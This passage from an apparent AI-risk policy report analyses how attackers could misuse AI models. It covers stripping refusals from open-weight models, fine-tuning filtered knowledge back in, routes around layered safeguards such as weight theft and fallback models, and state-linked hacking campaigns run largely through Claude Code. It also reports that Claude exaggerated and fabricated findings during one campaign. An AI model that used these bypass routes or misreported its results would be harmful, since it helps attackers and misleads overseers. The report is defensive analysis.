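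These obstacles affect the three attackers differently. The ransomware crew already builds tools around models, so it should have little trouble removing refusals. The group of eight has a member who can run a model locally and enough money to hire someone who can retrain one. Its two biologists could help judge the data. The technician could pay for the computing out of her few hundred dollars, but she has only used chatbots, so she would have to learn the technical skills or find a copy that someone else has altered.

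### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. Their team at OpenAI therefore altered the larger model before release, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

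The team simulated an attacker who could not have built a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. That computing budget alone is more than twice the total budget of the group of eight, and it matches or exceeds the most that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. OpenAI also used its own training methods, which are probably better than any criminal group's. The test therefore involved more effort than any of the three middle-tier attackers could be expected to make.

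The altered model almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and below o3 on the others. On four other tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about creating biological threats, but fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

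That pattern is worrying in the technician's case because the model was good at planning, where she is weak, and her eight years of troubleshooting practice could make up for its weakness there. A novice would lack both skills. Most of these tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so they can't show that she would succeed with the model's help. But comparing the model with experts who have both skills could easily understate how useful such a model would be to someone who has only one.

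In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. The altered model's scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. They think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching publicly available software for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. A patient group could do that search on its own machines before approaching a victim.

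OpenAI based its release decision on two questions, given in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI judged the added risk to be small and released the model.

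This test was more demanding than those most open-weight models have had, but OpenAI simulated a very skilled attacker when it altered the model, then compared the result with a biology threshold about help for novices. Showing that the altered model gives novices too little help to reach "High" doesn't show that it gives technicians or small groups too little. To show that, OpenAI would have needed to test trained people using the altered model, but it ran automated tests instead.

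The result is also specific to gpt-oss-120b, which is now an old model. On an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research institute, it scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. The index doesn't measure biology, and the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap. But OpenAI offered reassurance partly on the grounds that its altered model performed below o3, and nobody can assume this of the best open models released since.

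### Defences built into the weights

Because users can easily undo refusals, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of suspicious terms, in some cases followed by a classifier, to remove 8 or 9% of the documents from language models' training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly broke one of those other defences.

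However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user supplies it. This weakness matters more for trained attackers than for novices, who may not know what information is missing. The group's two biologists could find relevant papers and tell whether the model had interpreted them correctly. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little when people can look up the same information. That is a fair point about finding facts, but a weaker one about applying them to a problem. Combining filtering with another defence made the models harder to use in this way, though no combination withstood an attack that paired retraining with supplied information.

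This study tested small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Results from a larger model are less encouraging. OpenAI reused an older filter for gpt-oss and roughly halved some biological data. It compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction. Their biology scores were about the same, so halving the data seems to have achieved little. Removing nearly all of it might have worked better.

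Maiwald and colleagues, many of them from AISI, tested much stricter filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models of several sizes on data without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models most. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' predictions about viral mutations improved only 36% as much as those of unfiltered models, while their predictions about other proteins improved 99% as much.

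Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance almost completely, for the $80 or less given above. The researchers hope that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. Between the models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters, size grew 20-fold and the computing needed for recovery grew about 50-fold. As a crude projection, if that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their biggest would cost roughly $27,000. If the cost grew only in proportion to size, it would be about $6,000. The group of eight could easily afford either amount, but the technician could not.

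These prices exclude the work of finding the data, which for protein models is mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They are more hopeful about controlling data, because their models had to learn each virus family from its own data and could not infer it from the others.

A newer technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training so that the developer can remove it before release. The developer could then publish the reduced version and keep the full one for vetted users. Like filtering, this technique would have to withstand people with time, money and relevant training. On present evidence, defences built into the weights force such a group to spend more and prepare better, but no published work has shown one that would stop it.

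### How much time a hosted model's safeguards buy

If open models reach the same abilities a few months after closed ones, safeguards on hosted models delay attackers instead of stopping them. The estimated delay depends on how researchers measure it.

As of 29 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index, up from three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. AISI measured hacking ability and found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

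The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. If so, four months probably underestimates the lag on real tasks. AISI's own results also vary by task. On separate hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a leading model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack against a company network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been the leader in hacking. A crew that wanted short answers would therefore have waited less time for a suitable open model than one that wanted an agent to run a whole intrusion.

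The next table shows how a delay would affect each attacker. It assumes that all three start on the day a dangerous hosted model appears, that its safeguards hold, and that altering an equivalent open model takes no time. The crew spends three weeks on each victim.

| Lag | Left of the technician's year | Left of the group's two years | Victims the crew attacks before it gets an equivalent model |
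|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 20 months | About 6 |
| 7 months | 5 months | 17 months | About 10 |
| 10 months | 2 months | 14 months | About 14 |

A ten-month lag would leave the technician only two months of her year, and she might fail if her project takes longer than that with the model's help. The group of eight would have more than half its time left in every row. Someone who begins a year after the hosted model appears would not have to wait. A developer that describes its classifiers as a defence against small groups should therefore say how long it expects that defence to last and what it expects to have changed by then.

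All the estimates compare today's open models with older closed ones, but someone planning defences needs to know when open models will match today's closed ones. AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict this for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have put an open equivalent between August and November. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for the end of July, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Open models may take longer than usual to match a large jump by closed ones.

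AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Several months is long enough to fix many software flaws, if defenders have access to those models and use them. Fewer such fixes exist in biology, where new vaccines and better detection may take years, and a model that can help make a known pathogen doesn't become less useful when a better model appears. AISI also cautions that its results cover only hacking, and none of these estimates measures the lag in dangerous biology separately.

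### How altered copies reach novices

Once one person has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and published the result, many novices who lack the skill or money to do this themselves can use it. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models were already public in 2025. The people who make these versions need not intend any harm, since many users just dislike refusals.

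If someone shares a jailbreak of a hosted model widely, the developer may fix the vulnerability. Nobody can fix an altered copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer, so the person who altered it doesn't have that reason to keep it secret. Sharing the copy also lowers the cost per user of removing the safeguards. If the alteration costs $10,000 and a thousand people use the result, the cost is $10 per user.

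A skilled group that trained a model specifically for biological weapons might keep it private, since publishing it would attract attention. That would limit what reaches novices, but perhaps not by much. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their altered model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Public uncensored copies also have refusals removed, and browsing tools are widely available. The rest of OpenAI's expensive work added comparatively little, at least on the tests they ran.

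Novices who can't alter an open-weight model can still use it without safeguards if someone more skilled removes the safeguards and shares the result. This weakens any assessment that treats each tier of attacker separately. A developer might discount novices because they can't alter the model, and more skilled attackers because there are too few of them to matter. For an open-weight model, a developer should measure uplift without refusals for every attacker it names, and test any built-in defence against the most skilled person likely to share an altered version.

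Redistribution also helps the technician by making up for the one skill with AI models that she lacks. She still needs a machine or hosting company that can run the model, and large models need a lot of computing power. Price is less of a barrier when someone else runs the model. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their makers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it tested.

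### The dispute over small steps and defensive benefits

OpenAI defended its release partly by arguing that the model added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already do with other tools. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm. The argument is sound for a single release when the alternatives are equivalent. OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect, because it altered only its own model and so probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others.

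This argument becomes a problem when every developer makes it. Epoch AI's index gives DeepSeek's R1 a score of about 142 in May 2025. Four later open-weight models, the last of them Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, score about 146, 146, 148 and 152. No step is larger than about four points, well within the uncertainty of the scores, but together they add more than the eight points that separate open models from closed ones. Each developer could have said truthfully that its model barely advanced the frontier. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps doesn't take open models past a dangerous threshold.

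OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have so few ways to intervene after release. But a developer's inability to withdraw a model could also be a reason to give more weight to its total risk, including the risk after people learn to use it better and combine it with new tools.

Supporters of open release also argue that it helps defenders. According to AISI, organisations can run an open model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights. A small security firm that can't get permission to use a hosted model for penetration testing could use an open one instead.

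Zhang doubts that collective defence will outweigh the help to attackers. Defenders have to protect against every weakness when an attacker needs only one, and they can't yet trust AI tools enough to run them unsupervised in important systems. He cites early polling of experts that suggests a short-term advantage for attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has linked cheap open models to falling attack costs, expects much the same, according to Martin. That advantage may not last, because defenders can improve their tools too. Conclusions about hacking also don't carry over to biology, where an open model may help to develop treatments but can't protect a population the way a company patches its software.

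These trade-offs would be easier to judge if developers publicly described the attackers they had in mind, but major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have mostly not done so. Zhang's survey of published frameworks did not include either company or the makers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, though it covered some others that release open weights, including OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Google DeepMind (Gemma). Zhang observes that the companies most exposed after release have the least developed public language for describing attackers. They may have done more in private, and publishing a description would not by itself make a model safer.

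Without a framework from the developer, outsiders have to rely on tests by others. AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience they require, using much the same tiers as Goemans and colleagues. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every tier, including apprentice and practitioner. This is useful evidence about what a crew could hand over to the model, but it doesn't measure how much more the crew could do with the model than without it. For biology, there appears to be no comparable public test of these newer open models with trained people.

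## Classifying contractors, proxies and hacktivists aligned with states

Security standards and safety frameworks often divide attackers into states and everyone else. A hacking contractor who sometimes works for an intelligence service doesn't fit neatly into either category. He may have the skill and budget of an ordinary criminal crew, but for a particular job the service may give him a list of targets, a secret software flaw or an assurance that the police will leave him alone. Such contractors are state-aligned, meaning they serve a state's aims without formally being part of it. So are proxies, which are outside organisations that act on a state's behalf, and some hacktivists, who break into computers for a political cause.

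### What a state can supply

A group's tie to a state can take at least five forms, and one group may have several at once.

| Form of alignment | What the state does | What the group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Chooses targets or approves operations | Targets, and sometimes tools or intelligence |
| Funding | Gives money or equipment without ordering particular operations | Money, and sometimes tools |
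| Contract | Buys a defined product or service | Money and usually targets; the contractor brings staff and tools |
| Toleration | Declines to arrest or extradite members | Protection from arrest |
| Shared cause | Nothing, beyond having the same enemies | Nothing directly, though official statements may suggest targets |

These ties differ in how much and how quickly they make a group more capable. With an undisclosed vulnerability from an intelligence agency, a mediocre group could break into a well-defended network the same day. Toleration adds no skill at first, but a group that doesn't fear arrest can practise for years. A shared cause may add only enthusiasm. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, saw hacktivists and patriotic volunteers play a growing role during 2025 in conflicts such as those between India and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia, but describing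 volunteers as patriotic doesn't show that any government helped them.

A group's ties to a state can also change while its members stay the same. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who produced propaganda for a local radio station. It linked him to Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. If that is right, a proxy became part of a state service without its staff necessarily gaining any new skills.

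### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known state-linked case involving AI. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

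Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. People chose the targets and decided what to steal. They also had to check Claude's findings, because it often exaggerated them and sometimes made them up.

The group's skill is hard to judge from this record. It relied mostly on open-source tools, and its custom work connected them to Claude. Anthropic nonetheless describes it as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that it handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those signs are better evidence of a large organisation than the tools, which anyone could download. GTG-1002 stayed at the top of the 832 banned accounts when Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from their risk scores.

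Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company reached that conclusion. MITRE ATT&CK uses a more cautious phrase, "likely China nexus", although that may reflect its house style more than a difference in evidence. Beijing denied involvement, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025). The denial is weak evidence, since a government would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible.

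Some security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These traces, such as server addresses, would have let other organisations search their own records for signs of the campaign. They would have helped confirm what happened, but might still have left the sponsor uncertain.

"State-sponsored" also doesn't specify the form of sponsorship. Even if Anthropic's attribution is correct, GTG-1002 could be a team of intelligence officers, a company under contract or a private group with government funding. Intelligence officers would be part of a state program, while a small company might belong in the middle tier.

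### Contractors, freelancers and official units

Anthropic's September 2026 report distinguishes more carefully between state bodies and people who work for them. The table lists six of its cases, only some of which involve hacking.

| Group | Apparent tie to a state | Evidence for the tie | Skill shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-based team monitoring dissidents | Contractor for government clients (medium confidence) | Briefings recommended actions that only a state could take | Automated a daily reporting process |
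| China-based operator recruiting informants on Uyghur units in Syria | Contractor for state security (low confidence) | Priorities matched those of state security; also drafted bids for government work | Ran a covert approach in Arabic without speaking it |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies (high confidence) | Responded to tasks from senior officials and shared a case-management system | Built and used surveillance software |
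| Consultant in Mali | Worked with the state intelligence service | Built a platform covering all three national mobile operators | One person, with Claude as the main engineering workforce |
| Russian drone developers | Freelancers who claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify | Their own claims | Specialised team that tested code on real hardware |
| Group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates | None stated | Intelligence collection matched state priorities | Found previously unknown software flaws with AI |

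In the two suspected contractor cases, the evidence for a government client is stronger than the evidence for a contract. A briefing that recommends police action suggests a government reader, but an official could have written it as easily as a contractor. Bids are better evidence of a contractor, because a government office has little reason to bid for its own work. Yet Anthropic was less confident about the operator who drafted the bids. That operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Putting pressure on people through those relatives would require help from China's domestic security services, which may point to a closer relationship than an ordinary contract.

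The Changsha group is harder to classify. It collected material on foreign militaries and governments, as an intelligence contractor might, but Anthropic says its hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China. The students may have been practising on nearby targets, looking for money or serving a domestic client. Their nationality and the material they collected aren't enough to tell which.

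The Malian consultant's case shows how much a sponsor can add to one person's work. He used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. A private programmer with the same subscription could have written similar software, but would have lacked access to the country's phone networks. Anthropic's ban ended his use of Claude for the project but did not stop the platform, which was already running on local models.

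The same report describes a group that appears to be part of a state program. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). The group targeted more than twenty organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

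This time Anthropic published indicators that security teams could use. Martin writes that experts largely applauded the report but notes that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Readers therefore can't tell whether contractors are a large share of the state-linked users Anthropic finds or only a few memorable examples.

### What Google's labels claim

Google's threat reports also describe state-linked groups using AI, with labels that differ in how much they imply about the state's role. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), which covers Google's September 2026 report, names two "China-nexus" groups, UNC6508 and Basin Castle, and an Iran-backed one, Calanque Ion, also called APT42. "Backed" means that a government supports the group, while "nexus" means only that the group has some connection to the state, which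 might be a contract or employment.

Some of this activity was still experimental. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a China-nexus group that used Google's Gemini models to design an automated attack system. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while it was still trying to build the system. A second China-nexus group combined several companies' models with publicly available hacking tools. Both descriptions could fit either an intelligence service or a competent contractor.

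Google's November report covers suspected Chinese groups and groups linked to Iran and North Korea, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. One case involved attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* attributes these attacks to "North Korea's MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE", but the sentence it quotes from Google refers to "suspected MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE". A developer that relied on the newspaper's wording would treat a suspicion as a finding. The choice of target doesn't show whether the attackers are criminals or linked to a state either, because North Korea has long used stolen cryptocurrency to raise money for the state.

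Shared tools make attribution harder still. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that a China-linked group was developing its own automated framework, while other attackers used public ones, including against American aerospace targets. Google also found a fully automated system that appeared to target French media, entertainment and education websites. One of its files contained a comment in Russian, which suggests that someone involved could read the language but is little evidence of who paid for the work. A criminal, a contractor or someone leaving a false trail could have written it.

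### A contractor, a front and a protected gang

Cases from before the latest AI models have clearer evidence of state ties, mostly because governments investigated them for years. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese police officers and employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes acted at the government's request and sometimes stole data on its own initiative, then looked for a government buyer.

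An internal leak in 2024 had already exposed much of i-Soon's business, so the evidence of a commercial relationship doesn't come only from prosecutors. If the fees roughly reflected i-Soon's costs, breaking into a single inbox would fall near the bottom of RAND's OC3 range. A private company with experienced hackers could do this work, even though the client was a state.

CyberAv3ngers presented itself as a hacktivist group. In late 2023 it took over industrial control devices at American water facilities, including one in Pennsylvania. American and Israeli agencies said the name was a persona used by people affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and in 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Guards' cyber command. The attackers probably got in through default passwords, which takes little skill. A state may therefore direct an operation that a novice could have carried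 out.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the front CyberAv3ngers had asked its models about industrial control devices. It judged that the answers added little to what other public tools could provide, though that judgement concerned old models. The queries also show that operators working with a state's involvement can still need help with basic questions.

Evil Corp, a Russian criminal gang, had both protection and direction from the state. It stole more than $100 million, mostly from banks and their customers, using software it developed itself. The US Treasury said in 2019 that the gang's leader had worked for Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence had asked the gang to attack NATO countries, and that the leader's father-in-law, a former senior FSB official, had used his influence to protect it. Both agencies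 belong to governments hostile to Russia's and published only part of their evidence, but they made specific claims about named people, which are easier to challenge than a general reference to a "Russian nexus".

The gang was skilled before any of the reported espionage. State ties gave it safety and some extra targets, but its members would have been dangerous middle-tier attackers without those ties.

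### How a sponsor-based scope misplaces groups

A developer might exclude "state actors" from its safeguard tests because states need little help and are very hard to stop. If it counts i-Soon as a state actor, it leaves out a contractor that might gain a lot from a model and might give up if access took too much time or money. If it instead counts CyberAv3ngers as ordinary hacktivists, its testers might imitate a few volunteers with public tools, while the real operators could ask the Revolutionary Guards for money, stolen credentials or specialists.

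The effect depends on the safeguard. For a hosted model, excluding contractors would be a poor choice, because classifiers and account bans apply to them as to anyone else. Anthropic banned every group in the table above. It also banned a China-based user who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon. It could not attribute the work to a specific organisation, but it needed to know only that the user was in an unsupported region and breaking its weapons rules.

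The sponsor matters more when protecting model weights. If a ministry hired i-Soon to steal Claude's weights, a kind of attacker that Anthropic's standard covers would be working for a kind of client that it excludes. The defences might still hold if the ministry only paid i-Soon, but i-Soon could be far harder to stop if the ministry also told it about a secret flaw in Anthropic's software.

A hypothetical population of 1,000 hacking groups, 100 of them with state ties, shows how common both mistakes could be. Thirty of those 100 have the capability of a strong state program, as do 45 of the other 900, perhaps because they bought or stole excellent tools.

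| | Strong state-level capability | Lesser capability |
|---|---|---|
| State ties | 30 | 70 |
| No state ties | 45 | 855 |

A scope that excludes every group with state ties wrongly leaves out 70 groups that ordinary safeguards might stop. It also includes 45 groups that are stronger than the safeguards were built for. That makes 115 misplaced groups, even if the developer knows every group's sponsor. There would probably be more if attributions were as uncertain as those in Anthropic's report.

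### Classifying by capability and resources

The obvious remedy is to grade groups by what they can do, regardless of sponsor. Anthropic has moved in this direction by removing the mention of state programs from its upper weapons threshold. On RAND's scale, the same contractor could rank at OC2 when looking for data to sell and at OC3 or above when an agency lends it tools.

In the invented population, perfect grading by capability would misplace nobody, but real grading would involve errors. If the developer misjudged 10% of groups, it would misplace 100 of them, which is hardly better than 115. The important improvement would be among the 75 strongest groups. The developer would mistake only about seven or eight of them for weaker ones, compared with the 45 that the sponsor-based scope includes by mistake.

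AI makes capability harder to judge. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, and that intent now better distinguishes states from criminals. This is a good reason not to infer a sponsor from a clever attack, but the claim about intent doesn't account for advantages that AI can't provide. Only the state could give the Malian consultant the phone networks, even though Claude could write his software. Claude could also draft messages to Uyghurs in Syria, but it couldn't threaten their families in Xinjiang.

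A capability grade therefore has to include whatever a sponsor lends for the operation, so investigators still need to ask who the sponsor is. Sometimes they can give a range of grades instead. If a contractor has OC2 resources of its own and a client that might lend it OC4 tools, a developer can test its safeguards at both levels before the attribution is settled. This takes more work, and the higher test may only show that the safeguards would fail.

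A sponsor also affects what a group may be able to do in the future. A lone hacktivist who loses a stolen account may have to start again, while a state-directed group can ask its sponsor for more money. Two attackers with the same grade could therefore respond very differently to a ban. Grading by present capability would miss this difference unless graders also recorded how easily each attacker could replace what it lost.

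Other institutions need the sponsor's name for different reasons. Sanctions apply to particular people and organisations, not to a category such as "OC3". After the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, American victims could no longer lawfully pay its ransoms, and the gang began disguising its attacks with other ransomware. Prosecutors also need to know who gave the orders and whether a suspect's government would hand him over. If it wouldn't, closing accounts and seizing servers may be more realistic than an arrest.

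Classifying actors only by capability would also hinder intelligence sharing. Anthropic found the propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track Wagner. Under a capability-only system, he would have been listed among thousands of competent writers, and there would have been no reason to send his details to the people most likely to recognise him. A developer can record the sponsor in a separate field, with a confidence level, and still choose its safeguards by capability. Separate fields would also limit the damage from a wrong attribution. If GTG-1002 turned out to be a private company, governments might have to reconsider whom to hold responsible, but Anthropic would still need safeguards against a group with the same capabilities.

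## Judging whether all the safeguard layers miss the same attacker

A developer who knows how often attackers get past each safeguard can multiply those rates to estimate how often they get past all of them, but only if attackers who get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next. In that case, if one attacker in ten gets past the refusals and one in ten gets past the classifiers, one in a hundred should get past both.

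When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure. A power station with two backup pumps can lose both at once if they run off the same cable. Testing the pumps one at a time won't reveal this problem, because each may work perfectly on its own.

### How one picture of the attacker gets into every layer

Safeguard layers can all miss the same attacker because they share an assumption about who the attacker is. Suppose a developer decides early on that its attacker has little laboratory experience and will need dozens of answers. The policy team sets its threshold at help for such people, and the evaluation team recruits them for its uplift trial. The classifier team trains the classifier on questions they would ask, and the monitoring team writes rules to find accounts that ask many of those questions. All four teams have done sensible work, but none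 has prepared for a laboratory technician who asks a few specific questions about procedures she half knows.

The trial finds little uplift, the classifiers block nearly every test question, and monitoring turns up few suspicious accounts. None of these results is about the technician, but they seem to confirm one another, and an executive might count them as three separate reasons for confidence.

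Anthropic's 2025 safeguards fit this description in part, because both the weapons threshold and the biological classifiers focused on people with limited expertise. Its newer classifiers depend less on who is asking. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that those on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and a block based on subject applies equally to professors and beginners. Coverage still depends on which subjects are blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, but continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. The classifier would probably still block a technician's question about a virus, but might allow a general question about growing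 cells.

Layers can share other weaknesses too. If similar language models check requests at several layers, harmless-sounding wording that gets past one may get past all of them. A false claim to be a professional could also weaken two layers if both the model and the people who vet customers accepted it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

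### Four layers and two kinds of attacker

An invented example shows how large the error from multiplying can be. Suppose that 90% of attackers are novices, who get past each of four layers with a chance of 0.05. The other 10% are middle-tier attackers, who get past each layer with a chance of 0.5. The average pass rate for a layer is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

A developer that knew only this average and assumed independence would calculate 0.095⁴, or about 0.00008. The true rate has to be worked out separately for each kind of attacker:

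0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.0063

Out of a million attackers, the developer would expect 81 to get through, but about 6,256 would, which is about 77 times as many. Only about six of those would be novices.

The layers in this example have no technical connection to one another, and for any one attacker the four chances are independent. The error arises because each layer removes mostly novices, so the attackers who reach the next layer are more skilled on average.

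| Layer | Attackers who reach it | Middle-tier share of them | Share who get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Second | 95,000 | 53% | 29% |
| Third | 27,250 | 92% | 46% |
| Fourth | 12,613 | 99% | 50% |

If testers recruited new participants for each of the four layers, they would record a 9.5% pass rate every time and see no problem. If they followed the same people through all four layers, they would see the pass rate among those who remained climb from 9.5% to 50%. A developer could treat this rise as a warning sign even without knowing which participants were skilled.

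The size of the error depends much more on the gap between the two pass rates than on how many attackers are in the middle tier. If only 1% of attackers were middle-tier, the true rate would fall to 0.0006, but it would still be about 72 times what the developer calculated. If middle-tier attackers were still 10% of attackers but had a 0.1 chance of passing each layer instead of 0.5, the true rate would be only 1.7 times the calculated one. Nobody has published pass rates for novices and trained people side by side, so the real gap is unknown.

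### Adding layers that skill alone doesn't defeat

Adding a fifth layer of the same kind would only halve the number of attackers who get through, because nearly everyone who reaches it has an even chance of getting past it. A layer that makes different demands would stop many more. Suppose skill doesn't help against it, so novices and middle-tier attackers each have a 0.1 chance of getting past it.

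| Layers | Share of attackers who get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Four that depend on skill | 1 in 160 |
| Five that depend on skill | 1 in 320 |
| Three that depend on skill and one that doesn't | 1 in 790 |
| Two that depend on skill and two that don't | 1 in 3,700 |

Tested by itself, the new layer would look slightly worse than the one it replaced, with an average pass rate of 0.1 compared with 0.095. A developer that ranked its safeguards by average pass rate would therefore choose the old layer, even though the new one cuts the number of successful attackers by a factor of five.

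Identity checks, delays and control of physical materials can all work this way. Zhang reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides protections into training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and the resilience of society. Control of materials belongs mostly to the last group, which AI developers don't control. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check who a customer is and what they want, and skill at writing prompts doesn't help an attacker pass those checks. The protections Anthropic lists for models at CB-1 all concern the model and its users.

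These layers can also fail together. The technician's job gives her practical skill, a respectable identity and a plausible reason to order materials. If both new layers in the last row of the table accepted her employer's name as proof of good intentions, she might have a 0.5 chance of getting past each, and they would be no better against her than the layers they replaced. Requiring a colleague to approve sensitive orders would be more useful, because her job doesn't give her an accomplice. The ransomware crew needs no laboratory materials, so it has to face different obstacles, such as defenders who notice an intrusion within hours and the difficulty of turning stolen data into money.

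Multiplying pass rates also makes sense only for layers that an attacker meets one after another. Someone with an ordinary Fable account faces refusals, classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and that organisations apply for it through the company's verification programmes. A dishonest employee of a verified organisation has already got past the vetting and doesn't face Fable's stricter classifiers. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of these layers. An auditor should therefore calculate each attacker's chance of success by each route, because stronger classifiers on ordinary accounts don't stop someone who can use another route.

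Two smaller routes are easy to overlook. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic has an older model answer instead (Opus 5 for biology, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity), so the answer a blocked attacker gets depends on the older model's abilities and safeguards. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. The product is much narrower than the model, but an auditor would want to know whether it checks that customers own the code they scan.

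### An audit of Claude Fable 5.2

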